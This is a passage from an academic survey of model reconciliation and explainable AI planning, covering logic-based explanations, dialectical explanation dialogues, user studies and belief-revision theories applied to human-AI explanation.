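The argument assumes nothing about the human, so the update would succeed even if she were wrong about everything. This is useful for an algorithm, but it is weak evidence that real explanations will work, since the update by definition adds the message to her knowledge base whether or not a real driver would believe it.

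The same reasoning makes these explanations monotonic. Whatever else the human learns from the system, φ still follows, as long as later repairs keep the statements in ε. One more true fact could still invalidate Fetch's plan because a plan counts as valid if it works in at least one situation, and each new statement can rule out situations. The fact that the robot must be crouched to move ruled out the last situation in which the human's version of the plan succeeded.

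For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover validity. Suppose the system plans a route over the hills. The driver believes the hill road requires snow chains, which she doesn't have, but she knows of a coast road to the same town. The system has no rule about chains. Nothing it could tell her about the hill road contradicts her beliefs, since in her base she can always take the coast road. The update therefore removes nothing, and the plan remains impossible in her base. Vasileiou and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that every mistaken statement in the human's base has a correct counterpart in the system's base that can replace it.

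### Conclusions that depend on what is missing

A similar failure occurs in logics with defaults, which are rules that apply unless there is a reason to think otherwise, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins." Classical logic handles such rules poorly because adding a statement never removes a conclusion, whereas learning that a bird is a penguin should make one stop believing that it flies.

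Answer set programming is a widely used way of reasoning with defaults. In its notation the rule about birds reads:

flies ← bird, not penguin

The arrow points from the conditions to the conclusion. The word "not" means that there is no ground for believing "penguin", which is weaker than having a ground for believing that the animal is something else. A program is a set of such rules and facts, and an answer set is a set of statements that the program justifies. To test whether a set Y is an answer set, one deletes every rule with a condition "not x" where x is in Y, and then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. *A New Approach for Revising Logic Programs* (2016) defines Y as an answer set if Y makes all the remaining rules and facts true and no smaller subset of Y does.

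Take a system whose program contains "bird" and the rule. Its only answer set is {bird, flies}, so it concludes that the animal flies. The human believes just one thing, "penguin". The system sends her everything it has:

penguin
bird
flies ← bird, not penguin

The candidate set {penguin, bird} contains "penguin", so the rule drops out and the two facts remain. The smallest set that makes them true is {penguin, bird}, so it is an answer set, and it is the only one. The human's new program is therefore consistent and does not entail "flies". Because it is consistent, the 2022 update has nothing to repair, and the explanation fails even though the system transferred a valid support. To conclude that the animal flies, the human must also give up "penguin", although this belief conflicts with nothing she has heard.

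The problem comes from using a default rule. If the rule were written in classical logic as "if it is a bird and not a penguin, it flies", the system could reach its conclusion only by also holding "it is not a penguin". Any support would then include that statement, which contradicts the human's belief, so the update would remove the belief. With a default, the system can reach its conclusion without holding that statement, so it has nothing to send that would contradict the human.

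An explanation in such a logic must therefore specify what to remove as well as what to add. *Model Reconciliation in Logic Programs* (Son, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) restates the problem for answer set programs and defines its solution as a pair. *Model Reconciliation & Its Application in xAI* (Son, 2023) writes the pair as (ε+, ε−), where the system removes ε− from the human's program and adds ε+. In the penguin case, ε+ contains "bird" and the rule, and ε− contains "penguin". An earlier paper from the same group, *Conditional Updates of Answer Set Programming and Its Application in Explainable Planning* (Nguyen, Son and colleagues, 2020), already defined explanations through updates between two programs.

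Son and colleagues also cover the case in which the human draws a conclusion that the system does not. If the human believes that an animal is a bird and that birds normally fly, and the system knows that the animal is a penguin, adding that one fact makes her stop concluding that it flies, without giving up any other belief. In classical logic, adding a fact cannot remove a conclusion.

Allowing the system to remove beliefs makes the search harder, because it must choose what to remove as well as what to add. Son's general procedure picks a pair, tests it, and tries another if it fails. In his slides, Son writes "how to select?" next to the step that picks the pair, and suggests looking at what is relevant to the plan.

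The system's removal of "penguin" may also be unjustified. In the bridge example, the system has data that contradict the driver. Here it simply has no information about penguins, and the human may well have seen the animal. The removal is justified only if anything missing from the system's program is false. Vasileiou and colleagues assume such complete knowledge for planning problems, but the assumption is much less convincing here.

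### Running times and complexity

Vasileiou and colleagues compared their 2022 method with the planning search by Chakraborti and colleagues on standard planning problems. They again made the human models by random deletion, and stopped any run after 1,500 seconds. These are some of the results for BlocksWorld:

| Steps in the plan | Length of the explanation | Planning search | Logical method |
|---|---|---|---|
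| 6 | 2 | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| 6 | 10 | 500 s | 1 s |
| 26 | 2 | 1 s | 70 s |
| 26 | 10 | no result | 85 s |

Neither the planning search nor the logical method is better overall. The planning search slows down as explanations get longer, while the logical method slows down as plans get longer because its knowledge base contains a copy of every rule for each time step. The version of the logical method in this comparison starts by correcting any of the human's statements that are false under the system's plan. This speeds up the search but can add unnecessary formulas to the explanation.

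The hitting-set algorithm did better than the planning search in the 2021 experiments, which used twelve problems from three domains, and Vasileiou and colleagues described it in 2023 as the more efficient approach. When the researchers deleted several preconditions and effects from every action, the planning search ran out of time on all twelve problems, while the hitting-set algorithm solved each in between 0.2 and 136.5 seconds. The planning search was sometimes faster. With only one precondition and one effect missing from each action, it solved one BlocksWorld problem in 9.5 seconds, while the hitting-set algorithm needed 125.

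Since the algorithm doesn't require a plan, Vasileiou and colleagues also ran it on twelve logic problems from solver competitions, each with four levels of damage to the human's knowledge base. It finished 46 of the 48 runs. The algorithm took 92 seconds to find one explanation that contained 708 formulas, and a person would need longer than that to read it.

Complexity theory helps explain why all these methods struggle with larger problems. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) observe that an explanation always exists in the planning setting, since a model patch will do. Finding a short one is hard. They prove that deciding whether an explanation with exactly k edits exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

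Problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ have the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, a condition holds that one can check quickly?" Here X is a set of k edits, Y is any shorter plan, and the condition is that Y fails once the human has made the edits. Problems in the better-known class NP have only the first part, "is there an X?", as in sudoku, where anyone can check a completed grid quickly. Even checking a proposed explanation is hard, because one has to rule out every shorter plan. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class.

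The 2021 paper reports the same complexity for the logical version, where the problem is to decide whether there is a small enough support such that φ is true in every situation where the support is true. Dropping the plan therefore does not make the problem easier in the worst case. The difference in running times comes from the search strategy and the highly optimised logic solvers that the hitting-set algorithm can use.

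Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) use this two-part structure in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*. They translate the task into a planning problem with two opposing agents, a leader that picks the explanation and a follower that checks whether it is valid. Sreedharan and Bercher also note that most existing methods still rely on blind breadth-first search.

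### A test with a truck

In the 2022 article, Vasileiou and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people with hybrid planning, where quantities such as fuel change continuously, since earlier studies had used ordinary planning tasks. They recruited 100 participants online, all with at least some undergraduate education, and assigned 50 to receive an explanation and 50 to a control group.

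Each participant had to plan a truck's route to deliver a package from city A to city E. Only one of the five cities, C, had a fuel pump. The instructions said that the truck burned one gallon per mile, but it actually burned two. At the stated rate, the truck could drive straight to E, but at the true rate it would run out of fuel on the way unless it first went to C.

The researchers kept only participants who produced a plan that worked under the false figure and failed under the true one. This left 35 people in the explanation group and 37 in the control group. The researchers told both groups which actions in their plans were wrong. The explanation group also read an explanation of the error and watched an animation of their own plan, in which the truck ran out of fuel. Both groups then had to correct their plans without being able to test them.

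In the explanation group, 32 of 35 participants (91%) produced a working plan, compared with 9 of 37 (24%) in the control group. The explanation group also averaged 6 out of 8 on questions about what had gone wrong.

The difference is large, and this is a stronger test than the study with the 27 commanders, which had no control group. Dropping people who failed the first task may have favoured good planners, as the researchers acknowledge, but the same rule applied to both groups.

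The experiment provides more limited evidence about the logical theory. The researchers wrote the explanation by hand. Only one number in the instructions was wrong, so there was nothing for an algorithm to select, and no group received a longer explanation for comparison. The animation may also have helped participants by showing them where their plan failed, which spared them some of the inference that the theory assumes people can do unaided. The results show that people can use a missing fact once they have it, but not that the smallest set of formulas is the best one to send.

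The researchers also knew exactly what participants believed about the truck, because they had given them that information a few minutes earlier. The researchers then announced that the original instructions contained errors, so participants had little reason to defend the old figure and no opportunity to question the new one.

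## Explanation as a dialogue that aims at understanding without agreement

Vasileiou and colleagues (2024) replace single messages, such as the correction in the truck study, with a dialogue in which the human asks questions and raises objections until she has none left. They call this approach dialectical reconciliation. By the end of the dialogue, she should understand why the system reached its conclusion, even if she still thinks it is wrong.

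The case for a dialogue is strongest when the human and the system differ on many points. To explain itself in one message, the system has to guess those differences in advance, and every wrong guess either wastes part of the message or leaves a gap. In a dialogue, it can start without a model of the human, because her questions show where she needs more explanation. Later work, such as *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025), uses such dialogues to build that model. Vasileiou and colleagues also cite the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber for the claim that people understand things better when they argue about them.

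With a single message, the system can also overrule an objection without answering it. Suppose the driver thinks the detour is jammed and that nobody should take a jammed road. The system tells her that the bridge is closed, that the ferry is out of service, and that these two facts together mean she should take the detour. Her belief about the jam now conflicts with that conclusion, so the 2022 update can delete it from the human model, although she has heard nothing about traffic. In a dialogue, she can bring up the jam, and the system has to say why it thinks the road is clear.

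Agreement is also a poor test of whether an explanation has worked. A driver might learn that the recommendation rests on a police report that she knows is hours old. She understands the recommendation better than someone who simply follows it, and she has good reason to ignore it. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore let their dialogues end with the move "understand", which they chose over "agree" or "accept".

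### Arguments and moves

An argument is a pair ⟨Γ, φ⟩, where Γ is a minimal consistent set of premises that supports the claim φ and is taken from the speaker's own belief base. Two arguments are counterarguments to each other if their premises cannot all be true together.

The human opens the dialogue by asking about the explanandum, and the two sides then take turns. Neither can see the other's base, but both can see a public record of everything said so far. After the opening, these rules apply:

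| Move | Who can make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| query γ | the human | γ is a premise of one of the system's arguments, she has not asked about it before, and her base does not entail it |
| support γ | the system | she has just asked about γ, and the system has an argument for it that it has not yet given |
| refute γ | either | γ is a premise or claim of the other side's argument, and the speaker has an unused counterargument |
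| understand | either | the speaker has no other move |

In a refutation, speakers may combine their own beliefs with statements the other side has made. They can therefore argue from a premise they do not hold, as people do when they say "but by your own account…".

Each side also follows a fixed order of preference. The human refutes if she can, asks a question if she can't, and says that she understands if she can do neither. The system first tries to support, then to refute, and otherwise says that it understands. If several arguments would work, both choose the one with the fewest premises.

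### The nine-move example

Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the rules with these two bases:

KBa = {a, b, a ∧ b → c, d, d → ¬e, f, f → d}
KBh = {e, e → ¬c, g, g ∧ a → ¬f}

The first three letters can keep the meanings they had in the ferry example: the bridge is closed (a), the ferry is out of service (b), and the driver should take the detour (c). The others can stand for further facts about the roads:

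- d: traffic on the detour is moving.
- e: the detour is jammed.
- f: the police are directing traffic on the detour.
- g: the town has only one police patrol.

The system's base entails c, while the human's entails ¬c because she believes the detour is jammed. Her last rule means that if there is only one patrol and the bridge is closed, the police are not on the detour, presumably because they are at the bridge.

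| Move | Premises | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human queries c | none | none |
| 2. System supports c | a, b, a ∧ b → c | c |
| 3. Human refutes c | e, e → ¬c | ¬c |
| 4. System refutes e | d, d → ¬e | ¬e |
| 5. Human queries d | none | none |
| 6. System supports d | f, f → d | d |
| 7. Human refutes f | g, a, g ∧ a → ¬f | ¬f |
| 8. System understands | none | none |
| 9. Human understands | none | none |

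The dialogue reveals reasons that a single message would have left out. The driver learns that the system thinks traffic is moving because it thinks the police are there. In move 7 she argues that the police must be elsewhere, citing the system's own statement that the bridge is closed.

The system never answers this objection. Yet after the dialogue, her base gains the system's premises and loses whatever conflicts with them, including the rule g ∧ a → ¬f on which the objection rested. The base now contains f, which she had just disputed.

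The example shows how the moves work, but under the printed rules the system should have continued, because it still had a counterargument. It believes f and a, and it can use the driver's rule g ∧ a → ¬f. Together these entail ¬g, so the system could have replied that the police are on the detour while the bridge is closed, and that by her own rule the town must have more than one patrol. The driver also stops early, since she could still ask why the system believes the bridge is closed.

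### Whose beliefs the dialogue changes

Vasileiou and colleagues can regard the deletion as harmless because KBh in this theory represents what the human thinks the system believes. When the driver's base contains e, she thinks the system believes the detour is jammed. If the system tells her otherwise, she corrects her belief about the system without changing her own view of the road. The researchers remark in a footnote that she therefore has no qualms about adopting its statements.

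This reading makes sense of the update but fits the dialogue less well. Her objection in move 7 would then mean something like "I thought you believed that the town has only one patrol". "I don't" would be a sufficient reply, but none of the four moves allows it, because the system can only offer arguments. At the end her base still contains g, which the system does not believe, so the base is partly wrong even as a picture of the system.

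The more serious limitation is that the formalism does not represent the driver's own beliefs about the world. If she remains sure that the detour is jammed, no formula records it. A driver who understands the recommendation but rejects it ends up with the same KBh as one whom the system has fully convinced. The theory allows for disagreement but cannot represent it without a second knowledge base for what the driver believes about the roads.

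One could instead read KBh as her own beliefs, as in the other two theories. The disagreement would then be visible at the start of the dialogue, but the update would treat her as having given up an objection nobody had answered.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem is that every dialogue ends. Both bases are finite and nobody may repeat a move, so the available moves eventually run out. The dialogue also cannot get stuck, because a speaker with nothing else to say can always say "understand".

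That condition gives "understand" an unusual meaning. The human must say that she understands once she has no questions or objections left, and she may not say so earlier. The rules include no test of whether she has grasped anything. They also don't allow for a driver who has heard enough after three moves, or who has an objection but can't put it into words.

The second theorem states that every dialogue that ends is successful, meaning that adding some selection of the system's arguments to KBh makes KBh entail everything the human asked about. In the example, she asked about c and d. The update starts with the system's most recent argument and works backwards until KBh entails both.

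Like the guarantee for single messages, the proof relies on the update always keeping the incoming statements. The argument in move 2 already entails c, so adding it to the human's base would have secured success on the original question before she raised any objection. The later exchange affects the guarantee only because she asks about d. A single message would also pass the test, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a dialogue. To give one, Vasileiou and colleagues need a measure of how much the human understands.

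### Understanding as similarity

Their measure compares the two bases in two ways. It counts the statements that the bases share, and it counts the literals (elementary statements or their negations) that both bases entail. If Bh and Ba are the sets of literals entailed by the human's base and the system's, the similarity Σ is:

Σ = w · 2|KBh ∩ KBa| / (|KBh| + |KBa|) + (1 − w) · 2|Bh ∩ Ba| / (|Bh| + |Ba|)

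The vertical bars give the number of members of a set, and w, a number between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two parts. The researchers set w to 0.5. In the example, KBa has seven statements and entails the six literals a, b, c, d, ¬e and f.

| State of KBh | Statements (shared) | Literals (shared) | Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| before any explanation | 4 (0) | 3 (0) | 0 |
| after the single message {a, b, a ∧ b → c} | 6 (3) | 6 (4) | 0.56 |
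| after the dialogue | 9 (7) | 7 (6) | 0.90 |

Vasileiou and colleagues report a value of 0.50 for the single message. They appear to have overlooked the literal ¬e, which follows because the base now entails c and still contains e → ¬c. Including ¬e raises the value to 0.56, which is still well below the dialogue's.

It's less clear that the dialogue contributed to the difference. By move 6 the system has stated every formula in its base. If it had stated all seven at once, the update could have produced the same nine statements and the same score of 0.90, but that would be the soliloquy that model reconciliation was meant to replace. The score rises with the amount of information transferred, whereas the single-message method looks for the smallest sufficient message, so comparing them on this measure favours the dialogue from the start.

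The formula also counts copied statements as understanding, although the researchers describe understanding as a working mental model of causes, consequences and connections. A driver who had memorised the system's seven statements but couldn't apply any of them would score as well as one who could. A driver who had restated the rule a ∧ b → c in her own words, as the logically equivalent a → (b → c), would get no credit for it in the first half of the formula. The second half avoids this problem because it is based on what follows from the base, but it again assumes that she has drawn every conclusion herself.

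### Simulated dialogues

To test the method at scale, the researchers ran dialogues between two programs. They used 64 settings, combining bases of 200 to 800,000 formulas with four levels of conflict, and averaged five runs for each. In every dialogue, the simulated human asked about one formula that followed from the system's base but not from hers. The researchers compared these dialogues with the single message produced by the hitting-set algorithm from 2021.

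The dialogues increased similarity more than the single messages did in 62 of the 64 settings, and the messages did better in the other two, so the paper is nearly right to call the dialogue's advantage consistent. At the largest size and highest level of conflict, the gain was 67.6% for the dialogue and 37.8% for the message.

Given how the measure works, these gains mostly confirm that longer exchanges transfer more formulas. The dialogue with the largest gain took 556 moves and 863 seconds of computing, which is too long for a driver. But the experiment shows that a computer can find the arguments and counterarguments quickly enough in bases of moderate size. With 2,000 formulas, the dialogues took at most 2.4 seconds.

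### The disconnected robot

The study with human participants provides more direct evidence. Vasileiou and colleagues recruited 100 people online, and 97 finished. Participants read that they had bought a cleaning robot called Roomie, which would not connect to the internet even though the cable was secure and the app showed its status as connected. They all then asked the robot the same question, "Why are you disconnected?"

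One group received a single explanation, which the 2021 algorithm computed assuming that participants believed what they had just read. The other group could continue the exchange by choosing among four prepared counterarguments to the robot, and could stop whenever they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about Roomie's problems and rated three statements about the interaction on a five-point scale.

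| | Single message | Dialogue (all) | Dialogue, one question | Dialogue, several questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 49 | 48 | 11 | 37 |
| Comprehension (out of 4) | 0.30 | 2.60 | 1.18 | 3.02 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.94 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 3.74 |

The dialogue group did significantly better on both measures, and the difference in comprehension is very large. But the single-message group's comprehension score is suspiciously low. Each question had four options, so guessing would have produced an average of 1, and these participants averaged 0.30. The introduction probably misled them. For instance, it suggested that a flashing light meant the internet port was in use, which was one of the wrong options. The correct answer was that the battery was low.

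Only one of the four questions asked why the robot was offline. The others concerned the expired licence, the light and the outdated app, which a minimal answer to "Why are you disconnected?" does not need to cover. The researchers suggest that the single-message group may have done worse partly because it received only what the assumed human model required. The two groups therefore differed in how much they could learn as well as in whether they could talk back. A third group given all the facts in one longer message would have separated these effects.

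The figures for people who asked one question and people who asked several are harder to interpret because participants chose how many questions to ask. Those who asked several may already have been more curious or more careful. The study supports the claim that people learn more when they can ask for more. But it did not measure whether participants accepted Roomie's explanation, so the theory's distinctive idea, that someone can understand a decision and still reject it, remains untested.

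### A dialogue that the system can lose

Other protocols treat an unanswered objection differently. Castagna, McBurney and Parsons (2024), in *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue*, describe an exchange with winners and losers. The system first states an explanation, which the human must question or deny. After that, each side can state, ask or deny something, and concede or reject what the other has said. The system bears the burden of proof and must answer every attack on its explanation by the end of its turn.

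The system wins if the human runs out of challenges, concedes and leaves, and it loses if it has to concede first. In one example, the system predicts rain and cites a television forecast, and the human objects that the channel is unreliable. If the system accepts this objection, the human wins. A side with no further challenge can also reject the other's last point and leave. The dialogue then ends in a draw, which Castagna and colleagues call a rational disagreement.

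Under these rules, a system with no reply to the driver's point about the patrol would have had to concede and lose, or reject the point and draw. Either result would have recorded the unresolved objection. By the corresponding theorem, the system wins or draws exactly when its explanation belongs to an admissible set of arguments, meaning a set whose arguments do not attack each other and that has an answer to every attack from outside. Success therefore depends on whether the explanation can be defended against objections, whereas in dialectical reconciliation success is guaranteed from the start.

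The draw comes close to understanding without agreement, but it doesn't fully cover the driver's case. Castagna and colleagues assume that both sides already agree on the state of the world and on the language they use, so they differ only in their preferences. Model reconciliation, however, begins with disagreement about the state of the world. The same assumption weakens a second theorem, that the system transfers understanding to the human when it wins the dialogue, since the proof relies on what the participants shared before they started talking. The protocol is also closer to persuasion, because a win for the system means that the human now accepts the explanation.

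Castagna and colleagues did not test their protocol on people. They contrast it with several others that need more than one kind of dialogue. In Floris Bex and Douglas Walton's protocol, for example, a listener who wants to test an explanation has to switch to a separate "examination". More recently, *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) extended dialogue games to recommendations that experts work out together.

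### Conversations tested on people

Language models have made it much easier to let people ask questions in their own words, and three recent studies examine what people gain from doing so. None tests a formal theory of belief change, but each is relevant to an assumption behind the dialogue view.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of conflicts between goals. Their 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. They chose among 19 goals, such as shopping or a sports match, which could not all fit in, and tried to find the most valuable combination. One group chose questions from a fixed list and received template answers. The other group could ask questions in their own words, and a language model translated between them and a planner that computed the answers.

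Free conversation with the language model did not significantly improve task scores, which averaged 20.8 out of 27, compared with 20.5 with the templates. Participants nevertheless found the conversational explanations more helpful. Half of the conversations ended after one question and answer, which Fouilhé and colleagues take as evidence that a single answer was not enough in the other half. People evidently vary a good deal in their interest in a longer exchange, even when they have money at stake.

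In a pilot for this study, lay users often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added a tool that suggested some. In the main study, participants took about 62% of their questions from these suggestions. Dialectical reconciliation assumes that the human can produce every question and objection her beliefs permit, and it includes no move that lets the system prompt her.

A system could compensate by checking her understanding itself. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tried this with the language model Llama 3.1. They analysed conversations in which 277 people learned about black holes, the sleep cycle or a board game. Some people talked to a model with a basic instruction to explain, and others to one that was also told to monitor their understanding and adapt to it. The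 second version asked more checking questions, and its users sent more messages (9.3 on average, against 8.2). The added instructions sometimes helped people understand the topic, but the model tracked their understanding unreliably and tended to slip into monologue. The model dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

In the third study, *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about displays that explained an AI's decisions on credit card limits. Participants often drew conclusions that a display could not support. A chatbot then answered their questions with a suitable second display, but many of these misreadings persisted because the answers did not explain why the earlier conclusions were wrong.

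The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 participants. Each participant saw either a chart of how much each factor had contributed to an applicant's score or a curve of how the score would change with a single factor. A third of the participants had no chatbot. Another third had a chatbot that explained why the display could not answer certain questions. For the rest, the chatbot also provided a second explanation that could answer them. All participants then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. The display could not answer six of the questions, and the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

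| Correct on the six unanswerable questions | No chatbot | Limits explained | Limits explained and second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of factors | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve for one factor | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The chatbot groups also did better on the chart questions that had an answer, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often. They spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chatbot, which may account for part of their advantage. The extra time cannot explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, since they spent almost the same time on the study.

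These results favour dialogue over a single message. In particular, people gave up a mistaken conclusion more readily when the system both addressed the mistake and told them what they had wanted to know. Xuan and colleagues connect this with research on refutation, which has found that the best way to correct a misconception is to challenge it directly and offer a coherent alternative. The system comes close to this in move 4 of the nine-move example, where it tells the driver why it thinks the detour is not jammed. It gives no such reply to her point about the patrol, so a real driver would probably still believe that point after the dialogue, even though the update has deleted the rule behind it.

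## How the human's beliefs should be made consistent

The driver objected that the town's only police patrol must be at the closed bridge, and her objection was never answered. At the end of the nine-move dialogue, the update deleted the rule behind it. The update could just as well have deleted her belief about the number of patrols, or let her keep both the rule and that belief and reject the system's claim about the police. All three outcomes are consistent, so requiring consistency does not determine which one to choose.

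Philosophers have mostly asked how a rational person ought to revise her beliefs. A system that explains itself must also predict how the person it is addressing will actually revise hers, because its next explanation starts from its updated model of her beliefs. If the update deletes a belief she still holds, the system will overlook any objection based on that belief.

### The AGM postulates

The standard account of rational revision goes back to the 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose initials gave the AGM framework its name. Its postulates are conditions on the result of a revision, and they leave the method open. Let K be a belief set, α a new statement and K ∗ α the belief set after the revision. Three of the postulates matter most for explanations, given here in the notation of Almeida and Casals:

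- Success: α ∈ K ∗ α. The person accepts the new statement.
- Consistency: K ∗ α is consistent if α is.
- Vacuity: if ¬α ∉ K, then K + α ⊆ K ∗ α, where K + α contains K, α and everything that follows from them together. If the new statement contradicts nothing she believes, she keeps all her old beliefs.

*AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) ranks the principles underlying belief revision, with success first, consistency second and the preservation of old beliefs third.

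The success postulate has drawn much criticism. Almeida and Casals describe it as full deference to the latest statement, which overrides even firmly held beliefs but loses its priority once the person accepts it. A driver who thinks a bridge is open, and then hears that it is closed, then open, then closed again, would change her mind three times without considering who was speaking.

The postulates also leave much undecided when a conflict involves several beliefs. Suppose Alice believes that Charlie is worried and that, if he is worried, he has insomnia. She learns that he doesn't have insomnia. Either Charlie is worried and doesn't have insomnia, so her second belief is wrong, or he isn't worried and she can keep that belief.

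Katsuno and Mendelzon showed that, in propositional logic with finitely many elementary statements, AGM revision amounts to ranking all situations by how well they fit the person's old beliefs and then adopting the best-ranked ones in which the news is true. Falakh and colleagues build on this result. If Alice ranks "worried but sleeping well" above "not worried", she gives up the rule. If she ranks "not worried" higher, she gives up her belief that Charlie is worried. If the two tie, she suspends judgment about his worries. All three rankings are compatible with the postulates, and Almeida and Casals note that the framework offers little guidance on where such preferences should come from.

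### One belief or two

Suppose two drivers have heard that the ferry is running (p) and that the tunnel is open (q). One holds these as separate beliefs, in the base {p, q}. The other holds them as a single belief, in the base {p ∧ q}, perhaps because she heard both in one radio bulletin. The same statements follow from both bases, so the drivers have the same belief set.

Both drivers now learn that the ferry is not running (¬p). The base {p, q} loses p and keeps q, which plays no part in the conflict. The base {p ∧ q} contains only one statement, which contradicts the news. Removing it also removes q, so the driver with this base no longer has any view about the tunnel.

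AGM revision must treat the two drivers alike, because it works on the belief set, which is the same for both. Falakh and colleagues call this independence from wording a common but slightly more controversial requirement. They name the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's work on belief bases as a prominent approach that does not require it.

Whether the difference makes sense depends on why the base is written the way it is. If the bulletin was wrong about the ferry, it is reasonable to stop trusting it about the tunnel. But if a programmer happened to write two of the driver's beliefs on one line, q is lost only because of the notation. A system that uses bases therefore has to decide how to divide up a person's beliefs before it can predict how an explanation will change them.

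Revising a belief set by ¬p takes more than removing p. Since p entails both "p or q" and "p or not q", the drivers' belief set contains both. Neither contradicts ¬p by itself, but together with ¬p the first entails q and the second entails ¬q, so at least one of them has to go too. A belief set contains infinitely many such consequences of p, and the revision has to determine which to keep. In the base {p, q}, "p or not q" follows only from p and disappears with it. *Belief Dynamics and Defeasible Argumentation in Rational Agents* (Falappa, García and Simari) gives this as a reason for preferring bases, since some beliefs are held only because they follow from more basic ones.

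### What each theory lets Alice give up

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, extend the story of Charlie's insomnia in a way that separates the competing rules. Alice believes that Charlie and Diana are both worried and that worried people have insomnia. Bob tells her that Charlie doesn't have insomnia, because he has a coping strategy, and worried people with a coping strategy sleep well. If C stands for Charlie and D for Diana, and Alice's general rule is split into one instance for each of them, the case looks like this:

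KBh = {worried(C), worried(D), worried(C) → insomnia(C), worried(D) → insomnia(D)}
ε = {worried(C), coping(C), worried(C) ∧ coping(C) → ¬insomnia(C)}
φ = ¬insomnia(C)

If Alice adds the explanation ε to her base, it follows that Charlie both has and does not have insomnia. Four statements produce the contradiction: that he is worried, that he has a coping strategy, her old rule about him, and Bob's new one. Hansson calls such a set a kernel, meaning that no smaller part of it produces the contradiction, so removing any one of the four resolves it. The statements about Diana are outside the kernel.

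Vasileiou and Yeoh compare the possible revisions by measuring belief change. They list the literals that follow from the base before and after the revision, then divide the number that appear on only one list by the number that appear on either. Before the explanation, Alice's list is worried(C), worried(D), insomnia(C) and insomnia(D). If she gives up only her rule about Charlie, her list becomes worried(C), worried(D), insomnia(D), coping(C) and ¬insomnia(C). Three of the six literals appear on only one list, so the change is 0.5. If she also gives up her rule about Diana, she loses insomnia(D) too, and the change is 4/6, or 0.67.

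The same measure can be applied to other revisions:

| What Alice gives up | Belief change | 2022 update | 2024 dialogue update | Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari | Vasileiou and Yeoh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her rule about Charlie | 0.50 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| her rules about Charlie and Diana | 0.67 | allowed | no | no | allowed |
| every old belief that is not in the explanation | 0.83 | allowed | no | no | allowed |
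| "Charlie is worried" | 0.67 | no | no | allowed | no |
| "Charlie has a coping strategy" | 0.20 | no | no | allowed | no |

The 2022 update by Vasileiou and colleagues has to remove Alice's rule about Charlie, but since it sets no limit on further removals, it may remove everything about Diana as well.

In their 2024 paper on dialogue, Vasileiou and colleagues do limit which beliefs can be removed. The removed set must be subset-minimal, which means that no smaller part of it would have been enough. This leaves Alice one option, but in other cases it can leave more than one. In the driver's case, the system's claims about the bridge and the police conflict with two of her beliefs taken together, so a minimal update may delete either her belief about the number of patrols or the rule that sends the patrol to the bridge.

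The published update deletes the rule one step too early, when the base has gained only the statements about the police. Nothing conflicts at that point, because the base doesn't yet contain the statement that the bridge is closed. By the paper's definition, the rule should have stayed in the base until the last step, where the definition doesn't determine whether to delete it.

*Explanations, Belief Revision and Defeasible Reasoning* (Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari, 2002) drops the success postulate, building on Hansson's kernel methods. In the usual form of revision, a person first gives up enough beliefs to stop believing the opposite of the new statement, then adds the new statement, which is protected from removal. In Hansson's variant, semi-revision, she adds the new statement first and then removes at least one statement from every kernel, so the new statement may be removed too.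 The paper extends semi-revision from a single new statement to a set of statements, so that it covers explanations.

Under their rule, Alice may decide that Charlie has no coping strategy and go on believing that he has insomnia. This is by far the smallest change in the table on Vasileiou and Yeoh's measure, so if minimal change were the only goal, Alice should ignore Bob. The other theories avoid this result because they assume that she will believe him. That assumption is hard to defend when the driver can see for herself that the bridge is open.

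Falappa, García and Simari propose an operator that moves beliefs out of the strict part of the base and, where possible, preserves them as defaults. If someone believes that all metals are solid and learns that mercury is a liquid metal, her belief can become "metals are normally solid". Alice would similarly believe that worried people normally have insomnia, with Charlie as an exception.

### The explanation-guided operator

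Vasileiou and Yeoh object to minimal change. They argue that people who meet a contradiction want to understand it, and that this often leads them to give up more than consistency requires. Their explanation-guided operator adds the explanation to the human's base. It can then remove any set of statements, however large, as long as what remains is consistent and the explanandum still follows from it.

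They call this last condition "explanatory understanding". Under it, Alice understands why Charlie sleeps well only if her revised beliefs entail that he does. Understanding meant something different in the dialogue theory, where a driver could understand the detour and still reject it.

The definition lets the human discard every old belief that isn't part of the explanation, because the explanation is consistent and entails the explanandum by itself. In the example, the operator allows the same removals as the 2022 update. They can differ only when the human's own beliefs provide another way to derive the explanandum. The operator may then also drop part of the explanation.

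The postulates for the operator, listed in the paper's appendix, allow Alice to discard every old belief that is not part of the explanation. Inclusion restricts only additions, since it says that the revised base contains nothing beyond the old base and the explanation. Consistency and strong acceptance (the explanandum must follow) both hold if Alice keeps only the explanation. Reversion requires two explanations to cause the same removals if the same sets of statements would restore consistency in both cases. It rules out some combinations of choices across cases, but in any single case it lets Alice discard all her other beliefs.

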